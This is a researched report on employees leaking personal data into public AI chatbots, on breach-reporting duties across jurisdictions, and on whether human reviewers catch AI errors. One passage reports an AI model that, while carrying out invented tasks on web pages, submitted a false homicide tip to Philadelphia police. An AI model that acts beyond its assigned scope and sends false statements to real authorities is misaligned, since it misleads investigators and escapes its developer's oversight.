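After the floods of 2022, the Australian state of New South Wales set up a programme to buy, rebuild or raise flood-prone homes. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the agency in charge uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants to ChatGPT, with 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet contained data on 2,031 people, including contact details, dates of birth and health information.

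The authority announced the breach over a long weekend in early October, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025). That was more than six months after the upload. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reports that analysts were then still going through the file line by line and thought it might cover up to 3,000 people.

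The NSW Reconstruction Authority found no evidence that a third party had seen the data, but its public register of breaches listed the length of time the information was available as "Ongoing". Both statements can be true, because investigators can search the internet and the dark web for a stolen file but cannot search a provider's servers.

In late 2025 the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven reported that staff had uploaded 2,368 files to public AI tools in 30 days. The files included personal data about residents and colleagues. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience, not malice. The number of files cannot be compared with the 2,031 people in New South Wales, because a file may name one person or thousands. It also excludes anything staff uploaded before those 30 days.

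On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania discovered that someone had handled customer data with an unauthorised AI application. The data included names, dates of birth and social security numbers. The bank's parent company, CB Financial Services, reported the incident to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 11 May in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The company did not name the application, say how many customers were affected or explain how the data got into the tool.

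The law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) calls this the first such filing over unauthorised use of an AI tool. The bank's services kept running and its parent company expected no material financial effect, but the company still judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data.

RIZAP, a Japanese fitness company, also gives people health advice on behalf of their insurers. On 20 August 2026 it emerged that an employee extracting data for that service had entered personal information into an AI tool that RIZAP had not authorised. Several insurers then had to tell their members about the incident.

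地方職員共済組合, a mutual aid association for local government employees, reported on 4 September that personal information on 726 people may have leaked at a contractor (*委託先における個人情報漏えいの可能性のある事案の発生について*, 2026). The data included names, dates of birth and membership numbers, and showed which people had high blood pressure, diabetes or abnormal blood lipids. The health insurance society of the engineering group IHI counted another 210 people whose personal information was referenced by generative AI in work outsourced to RIZAP, according to Mimura's *IHIグループ健保、RIZAP委託業務が210名分の個人情報を生成AIに参照* (三村, 2026).

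A client, not RIZAP, disclosed that about 20,000 people were affected, as Morii (森井, 2026) points out in *｢約2万人流出｣を明かしたのは委託元だった*. The two notices therefore account for fewer than 5% of them.

The IHI society also reported that the leak was discovered because the employee admitted to it. An employer that relies on confessions will miss many leaks, and will miss more if it punishes everyone who confesses.

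### Why entering data can itself be a disclosure

No public evidence shows that an outsider misused the data in any of these cases. They are still leaks, because sharing information with someone who has no right to it is disclosure, and the company that runs the chatbot may have no such right.

OVIC's *Use of personal information with publicly available Generative AI tools* (2025) warns public bodies in Victoria that once staff enter personal information, the tool's owner may use it for purposes unrelated to the prompt, store it overseas and keep it indefinitely. The public body may then be unable to destroy the information when the law requires it to. In OVIC's example, a hiring manager enters the CVs, interview notes and references of five candidates and asks for six paragraphs recommending one of them. The provider's trainers later read the material to improve the model. The manager has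 disclosed the personal information of all five candidates.

Human review of the output does not undo the disclosure. In another of OVIC's examples, an employee uses a chatbot to write a parole assessment, and a supervisor spots the bad reasoning and rewrites the report. The rewrite spares the prisoner an unfair recommendation, but the prisoner's information has already gone to the chatbot's provider.

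Organisations routinely send personal data to outside companies, often by keeping email and files on another company's servers. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data on an organisation's behalf, called a processor, must have a written contract with the organisation and act only on its instructions. An employee's personal chatbot account gives the employer no such contract. Uploading a spreadsheet through that account can therefore be an unauthorised disclosure, even if sending it to the same provider through the employer's account would be routine outsourcing.

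Japan's rules on passing personal data to third parties may not apply to a cloud service whose operator does not handle the data. In *生成AI時代の誤送信事故*, a set of slides on the RIZAP leak, the lawyer Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) doubts that this exception could easily cover an employee's personal account. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned about generative AI services in June 2023, in *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について*, and separately cautioned OpenAI.

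A contract does not make every upload lawful. The employer still needs a lawful reason to use the data that way, and RIZAP was handling data that belonged to its clients' members.

The harm a disclosure causes depends partly on whether anyone read the data, but organisations often cannot find out. On 1 September OpenAI replied that it had not used the RIZAP data for training. Mimura stresses that this does not rule out that OpenAI stored the data or that its staff could view it. When the mutual aid association published its notice, RIZAP was still waiting to hear whether anyone at the provider had viewed the data.

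### Consumer and business accounts

Terms differ between providers and change often, but the main contrasts are fairly stable.

| | Consumer account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider may use conversations unless the user opts out | The provider usually promises not to, by default |
| Retention | Conversations typically stay until the user deletes them, and copies may remain for a time afterwards | The employer can often set the period, and some providers offer to store nothing |
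| Contract | Standard terms that the employee accepted | An agreement with the employer, usually covering confidentiality, subcontractors and notice of incidents |
| Control | Only the employee can see and delete the history | The employer can manage accounts and often obtain logs |

OVIC warns that concerns about disclosure and unauthorised access remain even after a user opts out of model training. The choice can still affect how long the provider keeps the data. In 2025 Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who allowed training on their chats, and kept a 30-day period for those who refused.

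According to Watanabe, the RIZAP employee deleted the chat history and switched off training right after the leak came to light, but neither step could change what the provider had already received. The timing suggests that training had been on until then.

An employee who buys a premium chatbot plan on a private credit card still has a personal account, so the employer has no contract with the provider and no access to the chat history. Some of the riskier tools do not look like chatbots. OVIC's list of publicly available tools includes the free versions of Grammarly, which corrects writing, and Otter, which transcribes meetings.

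Data can also leak through a business account. Watanabe ranks tools by how far the company can control them. In-house applications that reach a model through the company's own contract rank highest, followed by business versions of chatbots, AI features inside other approved software, and finally personal accounts and browser extensions. But even an in-house application is unsafe if an employee connects it through a personal account, or if it passes data to an outside plug-in that nobody has checked. WSGR Data Advisor adds that a supplier's security certificate may not cover an AI feature added later in a routine update, so an approved tool needs checking again when it changes.

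### How common is it?

The most quoted figures on these leaks come from companies that sell software to prevent them. These companies have real data because their products monitor what employees do, but they also have a reason to make it sound alarming.

In 2025 LayerX, which sells browser security, reported that 45% of employees used generative AI tools, that 77% of those users pasted something into them, and that 22% of the pastes included personal or payment card data. The 77% figure spread as "77% of employees paste company secrets into ChatGPT", but only about 35% of all employees (0.45 × 0.77) had pasted anything, secret or not. The share who had pasted something sensitive can be no higher than that, but it cannot be calculated from these figures because a few heavy users may account for most of the sensitive pastes.

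Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks company data, reported in 2023 that 11% of what employees pasted into ChatGPT was confidential. In successive updates that year, it put the share of employees who had ever pasted confidential data at between 2% and 5%. Readers sometimes confuse the two measures and conclude that 11% of employees leaked secrets. The share of employees is probably higher now than in 2023, since far more people use these tools.

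Both companies studied their own customers, who may differ from other employers, and relied on software to identify sensitive data. Such software detects card numbers easily, but it may flag a harmless sample file and miss a paragraph that describes a patient without naming them. Also, pasting even highly sensitive text into an approved business tool is not a leak.

The Dutch data protection authority has received more reports of breaches caused by chatbots at work, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*, but official figures undercount breaches because organisations can report only those they notice. Eindhoven's count is more useful than most vendor statistics because it covers one identifiable employer over a fixed period. If other municipalities also counted files with personal data separately from the rest, the results would give a much better idea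 of the scale of the problem.

### Which controls work?

An employer can block public AI sites on its network and devices, or allow the sites but stop uploads that appear to contain personal data. Data loss prevention software does the second by scanning uploads for patterns such as identity numbers. According to Watanabe, this software may not be able to read encrypted traffic, struggles with images and retyped text, and cannot monitor what employees do on their own phones. AI features built into other software are also hard to block by web address.

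The common argument against bans is that staff who find the tools helpful will turn to their phones, where the employer has no logs and the provider has no obligations to the employer. Watanabe similarly argues that unapproved use grows when the approved tools are missing or awkward and the rules are vague. This is plausible, but the four cases do not test it because none is known to have involved an employee evading a technical block.

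Blocking chatbots on work computers protects well against large accidental leaks but poorly against small ones. A nurse can easily describe a patient to a chatbot on a private phone, so a block may only move that conversation. To upload a spreadsheet with 12,000 rows, an employee would first have to email it out or copy it to another device, which takes deliberate effort and usually leaves a trace. Most people who upload files for convenience would probably give up.

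Giving staff an approved business account removes much of the motive for using a private one and puts the chat history where the employer can examine it. After its leak, Eindhoven blocked public AI sites and directed staff to Copilot inside the municipality's own systems. An approved tool also needs clear limits, because staff may take approval as permission to enter anything.

Staff can redact names and other identifiers before using a tool, or software can do it for them. Even good software is likely to miss something in a long document. If it catches 98% of identifiers and a file contains 50, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming that each miss is independent. Removing every name may not be enough, since a phrase such as "the only dentist in the village" still identifies someone. Redacting by hand also takes up time that the employee was using the tool to save. Redaction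 works best when the task does not need data about real people. An employee who wants help with a spreadsheet formula can use invented rows, and Watanabe recommends making sample data standard practice.

**Access limits.** After a breach in which a temporary employee uploaded data, the NSW Reconstruction Authority restricted manual downloads from its core systems, including the one that manages grants. This may be the most dependable of the four measures, because it works whatever tool the employee prefers. Someone who cannot export the whole list of applicants cannot upload it to a chatbot, approved or not. Access limits also reduce what an internal assistant can reveal and what hidden instructions can extract. But some staff need bulk data for their work, so the employer has to decide who they are and review the list as people change jobs.

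These controls apply to a contractor's staff only if the contract requires them. RIZAP's clients could have blocked every AI site on their own networks and still lost the data. A client can ask which AI tools a contractor uses, forbid the contractor to enter its data into any others and require prompt notice of a leak. It can also send the contractor less data.

When an employer discovers a leak, it should save a secure copy of the conversation before asking the provider to delete its own. Deleting the conversation immediately limits further exposure, but it may also destroy the only exact record of what the employee entered and any evidence of when they entered it. OVIC had no copy of the conversation in the Victorian child protection case.

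## When must such a failure be reported, and to whom?

The main reporting duties cover exposed data, serious harm and catastrophes. A hospital in the European Union that discovers a leak of patient data, for example, normally has 72 hours to tell a regulator. It usually doesn't have to tell a regulator that it sent a letter citing a nonexistent guideline, unless the false citation leads to something worse.

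### How the definitions differ

The table compares six legal definitions with a wider one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD definition creates no duty to report.

| Definition | Threshold for reporting | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach (EU, GDPR) | Any breach, unless a risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely; people affected must hear of it if the risk is high | The organisation that controls the data, to the data protection authority and the people affected | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible; without undue delay for the people affected |
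| Breach of unsecured health information (US, HIPAA) | Any disclosure the privacy rules forbid, unless the data were probably not compromised | Healthcare providers and health insurers, to patients and the federal health department, and to the media if over 500 residents of one state are affected | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery; for fewer than 500 people, the department can wait until 60 days after the year ends |
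| Material cybersecurity incident (US, securities rules) | A reasonable investor would consider it important | Listed companies, to the public on Form 8-K | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| Serious incident (EU, AI Act, Articles 3 and 73) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
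| Critical safety incident (California, SB 53) | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Developers of the largest models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Critical safety incident (New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Similar to California's | Large developers of such models, to a state office | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
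| AI incident (OECD) | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Nobody | None |

The GDPR has the lowest reporting threshold of the legal definitions. A letter from the Dutch government to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the country's senate, says the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must give notice of a breach whenever there is a risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, reported or not. It must meet the notice deadline even if it doesn't have all the facts, because it can send the notice in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice only of high-risk breaches and allowing 96 hours to give it.

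HIPAA, the US health privacy law, presumes that a forbidden disclosure is a reportable breach. A hospital can rebut the presumption with a risk assessment that considers how sensitive the data were, who received them, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. A provider's written assurance that it has deleted a conversation would help show that the risk had been reduced, but not whether anyone had read the conversation first.

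Under American securities rules, a company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay. When Community Bank's customer data went into an unauthorised AI tool, the bank's parent company filed its report on the fourth business day after the incident was discovered.

Most organisations that use AI will never report under the other three laws. The AI Act puts the main duty on providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for scoring credit or deciding on benefits. The EU has postponed most of the rules for these systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must inform the provider immediately. Providers of the most powerful general models separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The California and New York laws concern disasters. California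 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The United Kingdom has kept the EU's 72-hour rule for reporting personal data breaches. Organisations covered by Australia's federal Privacy Act must notify if serious harm is likely, and have 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Canada's federal private-sector law requires notice as soon as feasible if there is a real risk of significant harm.

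The OECD also defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's public monitor of incidents and hazards includes *Netherlands bans DeepSeek AI chatbot for public officials* (2025), an entry about a ban the Dutch government imposed over privacy and espionage concerns. A precaution can therefore enter the monitor before anyone has suffered harm. Such broad coverage is useful for research, but a legal duty to report so much would be unworkable.

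### Why a leak starts a clock and a false citation seldom does

Disclosure alone is enough to make a leak of personal data a breach, and the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) applied this rule to chatbots in August 2024. According to its *Caution* (2024), an employee who enters personal data into a chatbot against the employer's rules causes a data breach, and the employer must often notify both the authority and the people affected. In one case reported to the authority, an employee of a general medical practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot.

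If the employer permits the use, the authority does not consider it a data breach, although it is often unlawful for other reasons. An employer with a strict policy may therefore have to report an upload that a more permissive employer would not have to. But a permissive policy offers little protection, because the employer has then authorised the unlawful use itself and cannot blame an employee for breaking the rules.

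A fabricated citation exposes nobody's data. It may still bring a duty in three situations:

- Someone suffers a harm that a reporting law covers. In England, for example, a hospital must tell a patient about an unintended incident in their care that caused moderate harm or worse, whether or not AI was involved.
- A professional duty requires a correction, as a lawyer's duty of candour does. The lawyer owes that duty to the court and does not have to notify an AI regulator.
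- The false passage concerns an identifiable person. Under the GDPR, the organisation must correct inaccurate personal data and normally tell anyone to whom it has disclosed them. An invented fact in a patient's file is covered, whereas an invented guideline usually is not.

A fabricated rule could also lead to a serious incident under the AI Act, because the definition includes indirect harm and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. If a high-risk system for assessing benefits cited a nonexistent condition and officials unlawfully refused people support because of it, the provider might have to report the incident. Any duty to report would arise from the refusals, and someone would first have to connect them to the system.

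### A hospital with both failures

Suppose a hospital clerk pastes 620 patients' records into a personal chatbot account and asks for help with a letter about one of them. The letter advises the patient's family doctor to stop a blood thinner and cites a guideline that does not exist. The clerk sends it without checking it. The table shows the reporting duties that would follow if the hospital were in the EU or in the US. The dates are in 2026.

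| Date | Event | EU hospital | US hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 September | The clerk pastes the records and sends the letter | No clock, because nobody else knows | No clock, for the same reason |
| Monday 14 September | A colleague sees the conversation and recognises the breach, but says nothing | The authority may later argue that the hospital should have known from now | The 60 days start |
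| Monday 21 September, 10:00 | The colleague tells the privacy officer, who confirms the leak | The 72 hours start and end on Thursday 24 September at 10:00 | 53 days remain, until 13 November |
| Wednesday 30 September | The doctor cannot find the guideline and telephones the hospital | The hospital should correct the letter, but no reporting clock starts | The same |

The American reporting period starts a week earlier because, under HIPAA, a hospital is considered to know of a breach once any member of staff other than the person who committed it knows, or once the hospital would have known through reasonable diligence. European regulators generally treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first.

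Both hospitals have to tell the patients. In the EU, sending health data to an outside company without a contract will often create a high risk, so the hospital should tell the patients without undue delay. In the US, the hospital must notify the patients and the federal health department by 13 November at the latest, and also the media if more than 500 of the 620 patients live in one state. State law may be stricter. In California, for example, a licensed hospital has 15 business days to notify the state and the patients.

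If a listed company owns the American hospital and decides on Friday 25 September that the leak is material, it must file a Form 8-K by Thursday 1 October. A large hospital chain could reasonably conclude that a leak affecting 620 patients is not material.

The letter is the more dangerous of the two failures, but it does not by itself trigger a reporting deadline. That changes if the doctor follows the letter's advice and the patient has a stroke. Some American states require hospitals to report certain serious adverse events, and a European country may have its own patient safety rule. The provider of a consumer chatbot would not ordinarily have to report under Article 73, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system by default. If the provider's model is among the most powerful, the provider might have to report to the AI Office, but it would probably learn of the stroke only if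 the hospital told it.

The first half of this example happened recently at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Maryland. An employee uploaded a spreadsheet to an AI tool that the hospital had not approved, and the hospital alerted 3,182 patients, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. An internal review had found the upload. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026 and included names, record numbers and medicines.

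The patients received their notices in the week before 27 October, according to Redacción Médica's *Ojo con lo que subes a la IA* (2026). The file contained September data, so it cannot have been uploaded before September, and the notices went out within 60 days of the earliest possible upload. The hospital told the employee to delete the conversation and the file, and asked the AI company to delete its copy. Unless the hospital saved the conversation first, it lost the best evidence for the HIPAA risk assessment.

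### Should a fabrication count as a safety incident?

Aviation offers a model for reporting errors before they cause harm. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme for American pilots and controllers to report near misses. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person involved reports them within ten days. A hospital that catches a false guideline in a letter before sending it has also had a near miss. Reporting it could warn other hospitals that use the same tool and allow the provider to look for the cause.

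Reports would also help to count fabrications that nobody made public, which existing counts leave out. Laws that require a report only after harm is proven miss many of these fabrications.

However, the number of reports could be enormous. Going by the estimate from Zhao and colleagues, scientific papers alone would produce thousands a month. Regulators already struggle with volume. The Dutch authority received 37,839 breach notifications in 2024, gave 11,024 of them closer supervision and investigated 28, according to the Eerste Kamer letter. The total for 2025 was 39,407, according to a report on ccinfo.nl. If an agency also received a report for every invented footnote, it could easily overlook one about a dangerous drug dose.

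Another obstacle is that it is often unclear whether a model or a person produced a false reference. A duty to report only AI errors would give organisations a reason not to find out. It could also discourage staff from admitting mistakes, unless it came with protection like that offered to pilots.

The argument about volume rules out a general legal duty to report, but it doesn't apply to a voluntary scheme or an organisation's own log. After a fabrication, the most important step is to send a correction to everyone who received the document, and notifying a regulator does not achieve that. Compulsory outside reporting makes more sense when a fabricated source or rule affected a decision about someone's health, liberty, money or legal rights. The duty should cover such errors whether a person or a model made them, so that nobody has to prove which.

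### Penalties for late notice

The best-known AI case to include a charge of failing to report a breach ended without a ruling on that charge. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began its inquiry after press reports about the fault, according to its decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

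The fault had affected 440 users in Italy. The Garante held that OpenAI should have notified every European authority whose residents were involved, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains. Companies established in the EU can usually deal with one lead authority for their cross-border activities, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. OpenAI could not use it because it had no EU establishment on the day of the fault.

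In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Besides the missed notification, the fine covered the legal basis for training OpenAI's models, its privacy notices, its lack of age checks and its failure to run an earlier campaign, so the total is a poor guide to the fine for a missed notification alone.

The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. The judge reasoned that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland once the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante had argued that it could keep the completed violations and send on only the continuing ones, but the judge found no legal basis for that distinction.

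OpenAI therefore does not currently have to pay the fine. The Garante could still appeal when the Cross-Border Data Forum published *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the day after the ruling. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, since the court did not decide whether they were true.

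*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment by legal scholars, doubts that Ireland can lead the case. An authority's power to lead comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none when the events took place. The critique warns that otherwise a company under investigation in a dozen countries could escape every investigation by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine. The objection is particularly strong for the missed notification, because the 72-hour deadline had passed long before Ireland recognised the subsidiary. The EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point. Until then, the judgment does not relax the deadline for anyone, and a company without an EU establishment still has to notify each country's authority separately.

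Ordinary penalties for lateness are much smaller. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a theft of customer data 22 days late. In the US, the hospital group Presence Health paid $475,000 in 2017 to settle a case in which it took more than 100 days to notify 836 patients that paper schedules naming them were missing. Neither case involved AI, but the same deadlines apply to a chatbot leak, and Pinsent Masons warns that employers who miss them may face fines.

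In the Netherlands, 37,839 notifications led to 28 investigations, so an organisation that promptly reports a small leak is unlikely to face a formal inquiry. If it hides the leak and the authority learns of it from a patient or a journalist, it will also have to answer for the late notice.

### Deadlines that start only when someone notices

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form saying that it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

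*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was submitted and told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission. The police had not noticed the tip, which they then found in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

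None of the six legal definitions clearly covers the tip. No one has reported that it leaked personal data, it injured nobody, and it was far from a catastrophe. It might qualify as a hazard under the OECD's definition, since a false lead could have diverted a murder investigation. Anthropic nevertheless notified each government agency affected by this and similar incidents, and briefed the White House.

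Even if a law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the police would still have waited more than two months. Most of the deadlines in the table also start only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or decides what it was, so an organisation that seldom checks its systems can meet them and still report an incident months after it happened.

HIPAA's test of reasonable diligence partly closes this gap, because the reporting deadline can start running before a hospital knows of a breach if it would have found the breach by looking. The GDPR instead requires security measures suited to the risk, which should include ways to detect a breach. Neither rule helps with a fabricated citation in a letter, because there is usually no intrusion alarm or upload log to check. Whoever reads the letter before it goes out has the best chance of noticing the error.

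## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Organisations that use LLMs for consequential work often promise that a person will check the outputs. This assumes that a competent reader will stop a wrong output. Researchers have tested that assumption, with mixed results. In some experiments, reviewers missed most of the errors that researchers had planted. In a large hospital study, radiologists who disagreed with the software were usually right. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and much of it concerns software that reads scans, not LLMs.

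### Doctors and faulty drafts

The experiment closest to ordinary office work is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before sending it. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it properly, and the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply. 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

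Physicians who have learned about the weaknesses of LLMs can also be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half received the recommendations unaltered. Assessors who did not know each physician's group then scored the reasoning.

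The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The group with faulty advice also got the first-choice diagnosis right in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because three of the second group's six recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who did not look at the advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

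The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline, and incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. Bad advice can therefore make professionals less accurate than they would be with no advice.

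### Wrong advice about breast scans

The best-known experiment on automation bias predates most clinical use of LLMs. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the result the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

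*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with an LLM, in which 20 trainee radiologists were given 15 invented cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases and estimated the risk of cancer in each, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each trainee saw some cases with an estimate that fitted the findings and others with a deliberately wrong one, then rated each case and recommended what to do next.

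| Reviewers | Task | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Rate a mammogram | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Rate a mammogram | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Rate a mammogram | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage trainees | Recommend the next step from a written report | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees | Recommend the next step from a written report | 90.7% | 89.3% |

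Neither experiment measured how people performed without advice, so the falls in performance combine the effects of misleading advice and of losing helpful advice. The effect of experience also differed between the experiments. It protected the advanced trainees almost completely, but even very experienced radiologists were only partly protected. One likely reason is that the trainees read written descriptions, while the radiologists had to interpret images. The wrong risk estimates also differed from the appropriate figure by at least 33 percentage points, so a trainee who understood the description could see that the number did not fit.

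The early-stage trainees were less confident in the wrong estimates (a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the correct ones), but they often followed them anyway. When the case was a cancer and the AI estimate was too low, they recommended the right next step only 48% of the time, down from 92%. Each percentage comes from just 25 answers.

Reviewers can also fail to act because the software gave no warning. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this an error of omission and following wrong advice an error of commission. An eye-tracking study tested both by having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to Sánchez.

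False alarms did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of the cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% without AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A false flag shows the reader where to look, whereas a missing flag gives no hint. The study was small and its cases contained unusually many errors, but a similar problem occurs with text. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, describes omissions as particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A reviewer who can look up a false citation may still not notice that a discharge letter left out an allergy.

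### Where reviewers add value

A study in Radiology: Artificial Intelligence by researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, covered 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Software flagged suspected clots, and radiologists made the diagnosis. According to the trade publication RT, the radiologists agreed with the software on 97.8% of scans. When they disagreed, expert chest radiologists sided with the original radiologist 88.7% of the time.

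That works out at roughly 715 disagreements, with the radiologist right in about 634 and the software right in about 81. The radiologists also found 483 clots that the software had missed, about 15% of all confirmed cases, so removing the radiologists from the process would have been dangerous.

The study is less informative about automation bias because the experts settled only disagreements between the radiologists and the software. If a radiologist accepted a wrong result from the software, the scan counted as an agreement and the error could go unnoticed. The reported sensitivity of 99.2%, the share of clots that radiologists found with the software's help, could therefore be too high.

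A larger study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 lung scans in another American health system. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI tool flagged in the first year after it arrived, and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully, and the rejection rate alone can't show which.

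Follow-up scans do not settle the question either. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of these second scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients returned for a second scan, and they were probably not typical.

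In the same hospital system, some radiologists rejected half the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Two patients with identical scans could therefore receive different scrutiny under the same review policy.

Human review seems to work well for dictated notes. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians reviewing such notes remember what they said, an advantage that a lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted brief lacks. But review takes time. In a simulation described in the same paper, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

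The 111 specialists in a Chinese trial spent about 15 seconds on each report that a chatbot wrote for them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to the chatbot. The chatbot took the patient's history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and included these in its report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own than for those who had not used it.

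Tao and colleagues then tested whether the specialists had copied from the reports. They trained software to distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the reports wholesale.

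The study does not establish that the specialists would have caught a mistake. The researchers planted no errors, and a handful of wrongly accepted diagnoses would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes. The chatbot may also have suggested what most specialists would have written anyway. Its reports agreed with the specialists' notes on about two-thirds of diagnoses and contradicted them in fewer than 6% of cases. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the note blank.

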